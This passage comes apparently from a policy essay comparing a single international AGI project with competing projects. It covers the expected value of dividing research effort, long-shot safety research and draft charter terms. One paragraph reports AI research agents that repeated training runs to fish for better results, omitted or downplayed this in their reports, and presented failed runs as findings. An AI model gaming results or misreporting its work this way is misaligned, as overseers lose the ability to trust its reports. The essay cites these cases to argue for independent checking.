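A project that puts everyone on one theory could also refuse to rely on it until it had overcome its anomalies. Its expected value would then be q₁pu₁. If a false theory never passes this test, L doesn't affect the comparison, because neither kind of project ever relies on a false theory. With the same numbers, concentrating is then worth 0.15u₁ and dividing is worth 0.1u₁. So the large loss is a reason to divide effort only if a project with one theory is likely to trust it too soon or test it badly.

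Unfortunately, both are plausible. Suppose L is a hundred times u₁, the favored theory has a 25 percent chance of being false, and a false theory has a 10 percent chance of passing the project's tests. The expected loss is then 2.5u₁, which is more than the value of success. If a few critics could reduce the chance of a false pass to 2 percent, the expected loss would fall to 0.5u₁. These critics wouldn't need a better theory of their own, just as Priestley didn't.

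AI researchers could make false passes more common. Owen and Bye found that both agents in the invention test repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described this as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. In one experiment that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 percent of its runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. People caught all of these errors by checking the work closely. A project with a million AI researchers couldn't check everything by hand, and checkers that were copies of the same model might miss the same errors.

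### Long shots that one side would neglect

Competing companies have little reason to pay for research that doesn't help them sell anything. Suppose testing an unusual safety method costs 3 units and has an expected benefit of 10 units, spread equally over five companies. Each company would get 2, so none would pay for the test by itself. A single project would get all 10 and should pay. It could also give the work enough people to reach critical mass and keep it going for ten years, since no competitor could take its customers in the meantime.

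Competition does produce some safety research. Davidson and Hadshar point out that companies may publish safety work to look more responsible than their rivals, look for faults in one another's systems, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. These incentives favor work that outsiders can see and understand now. They are weaker for a method that may fail and that nobody could use for years.

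Separate projects are better than a single project at protecting an idea that one group of leaders thinks is wrong. Neural networks survived because the people who rejected them didn't control every source of money. An AI researcher whose employer drops an approach can now take it to another company or start one. If a treaty gave one project a monopoly on advanced AI, a researcher who did this could be breaking the law. The project's leaders would also be under pressure to finish, and the easiest way to free people and chips is to stop the work that looks least likely to succeed.

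The two arguments apply to different long shots. A single project is better for an approach that its leaders respect but no company can profit from. Separate projects are better for an approach that most leaders misjudge, as long as at least one leader doesn't. An approach that needs a frontier model, makes no money and looks foolish to nearly everyone would probably get no support under either arrangement.

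Merging training and merging research choices are therefore separate decisions. A high cost of training could justify merging training without justifying merging research choices. The models support merging research choices only where competing groups leave long shots unfunded, and a government could often fix that with grants to independent laboratories.

### What a charter would have to specify

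Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. To protect long shots, a treaty or a charter would have to settle at least the following:

- **The limits of the monopoly.** A ban on training runs above a certain size would leave small experiments legal elsewhere. A ban on "AGI research" might not.
- **A reserved share.** The charter would set aside some researchers and computing power for approaches that don't rely on the favored approach's main assumptions. Someone outside the favored approach should decide which ones qualify, or its variants will take the money.
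- **Who chooses.** Several independent selectors could divide the reserve, as long as each knew what the others had chosen. The charter would have to say who appoints them and for how long.
- **Minimum terms and sizes.** A team needs enough people and time to reach critical mass. A yearly review could end a long shot before it had a fair test.
- **Access for outsiders.** Independent researchers would need to test the project's best models, under security rules that the project's leaders couldn't use to keep critics out.
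- **Evidence of safety.** The charter would define in advance what a theory of safety must explain before the project relies on it, and who repeats the experiments. It should also say how much of the checking AI may do, and whether the checkers must be different models from the ones that did the work.
- **Waiting.** Someone must have the authority to delay a release while the evidence is unclear, and governments would need a plan for a rival that doesn't wait.
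- **Abandoned approaches.** When the project drops an approach, its researchers should be free to continue elsewhere and take their data and programs with them, except where this would be dangerous.

A monopoly could later ignore any of these rules. Davidson and Hadshar warn that checks inside a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. A reserve for long shots has the same weakness, especially near a deadline. The founding governments could make the reserve harder to cancel by paying several years of its funding in advance to laboratories that the project doesn't run.
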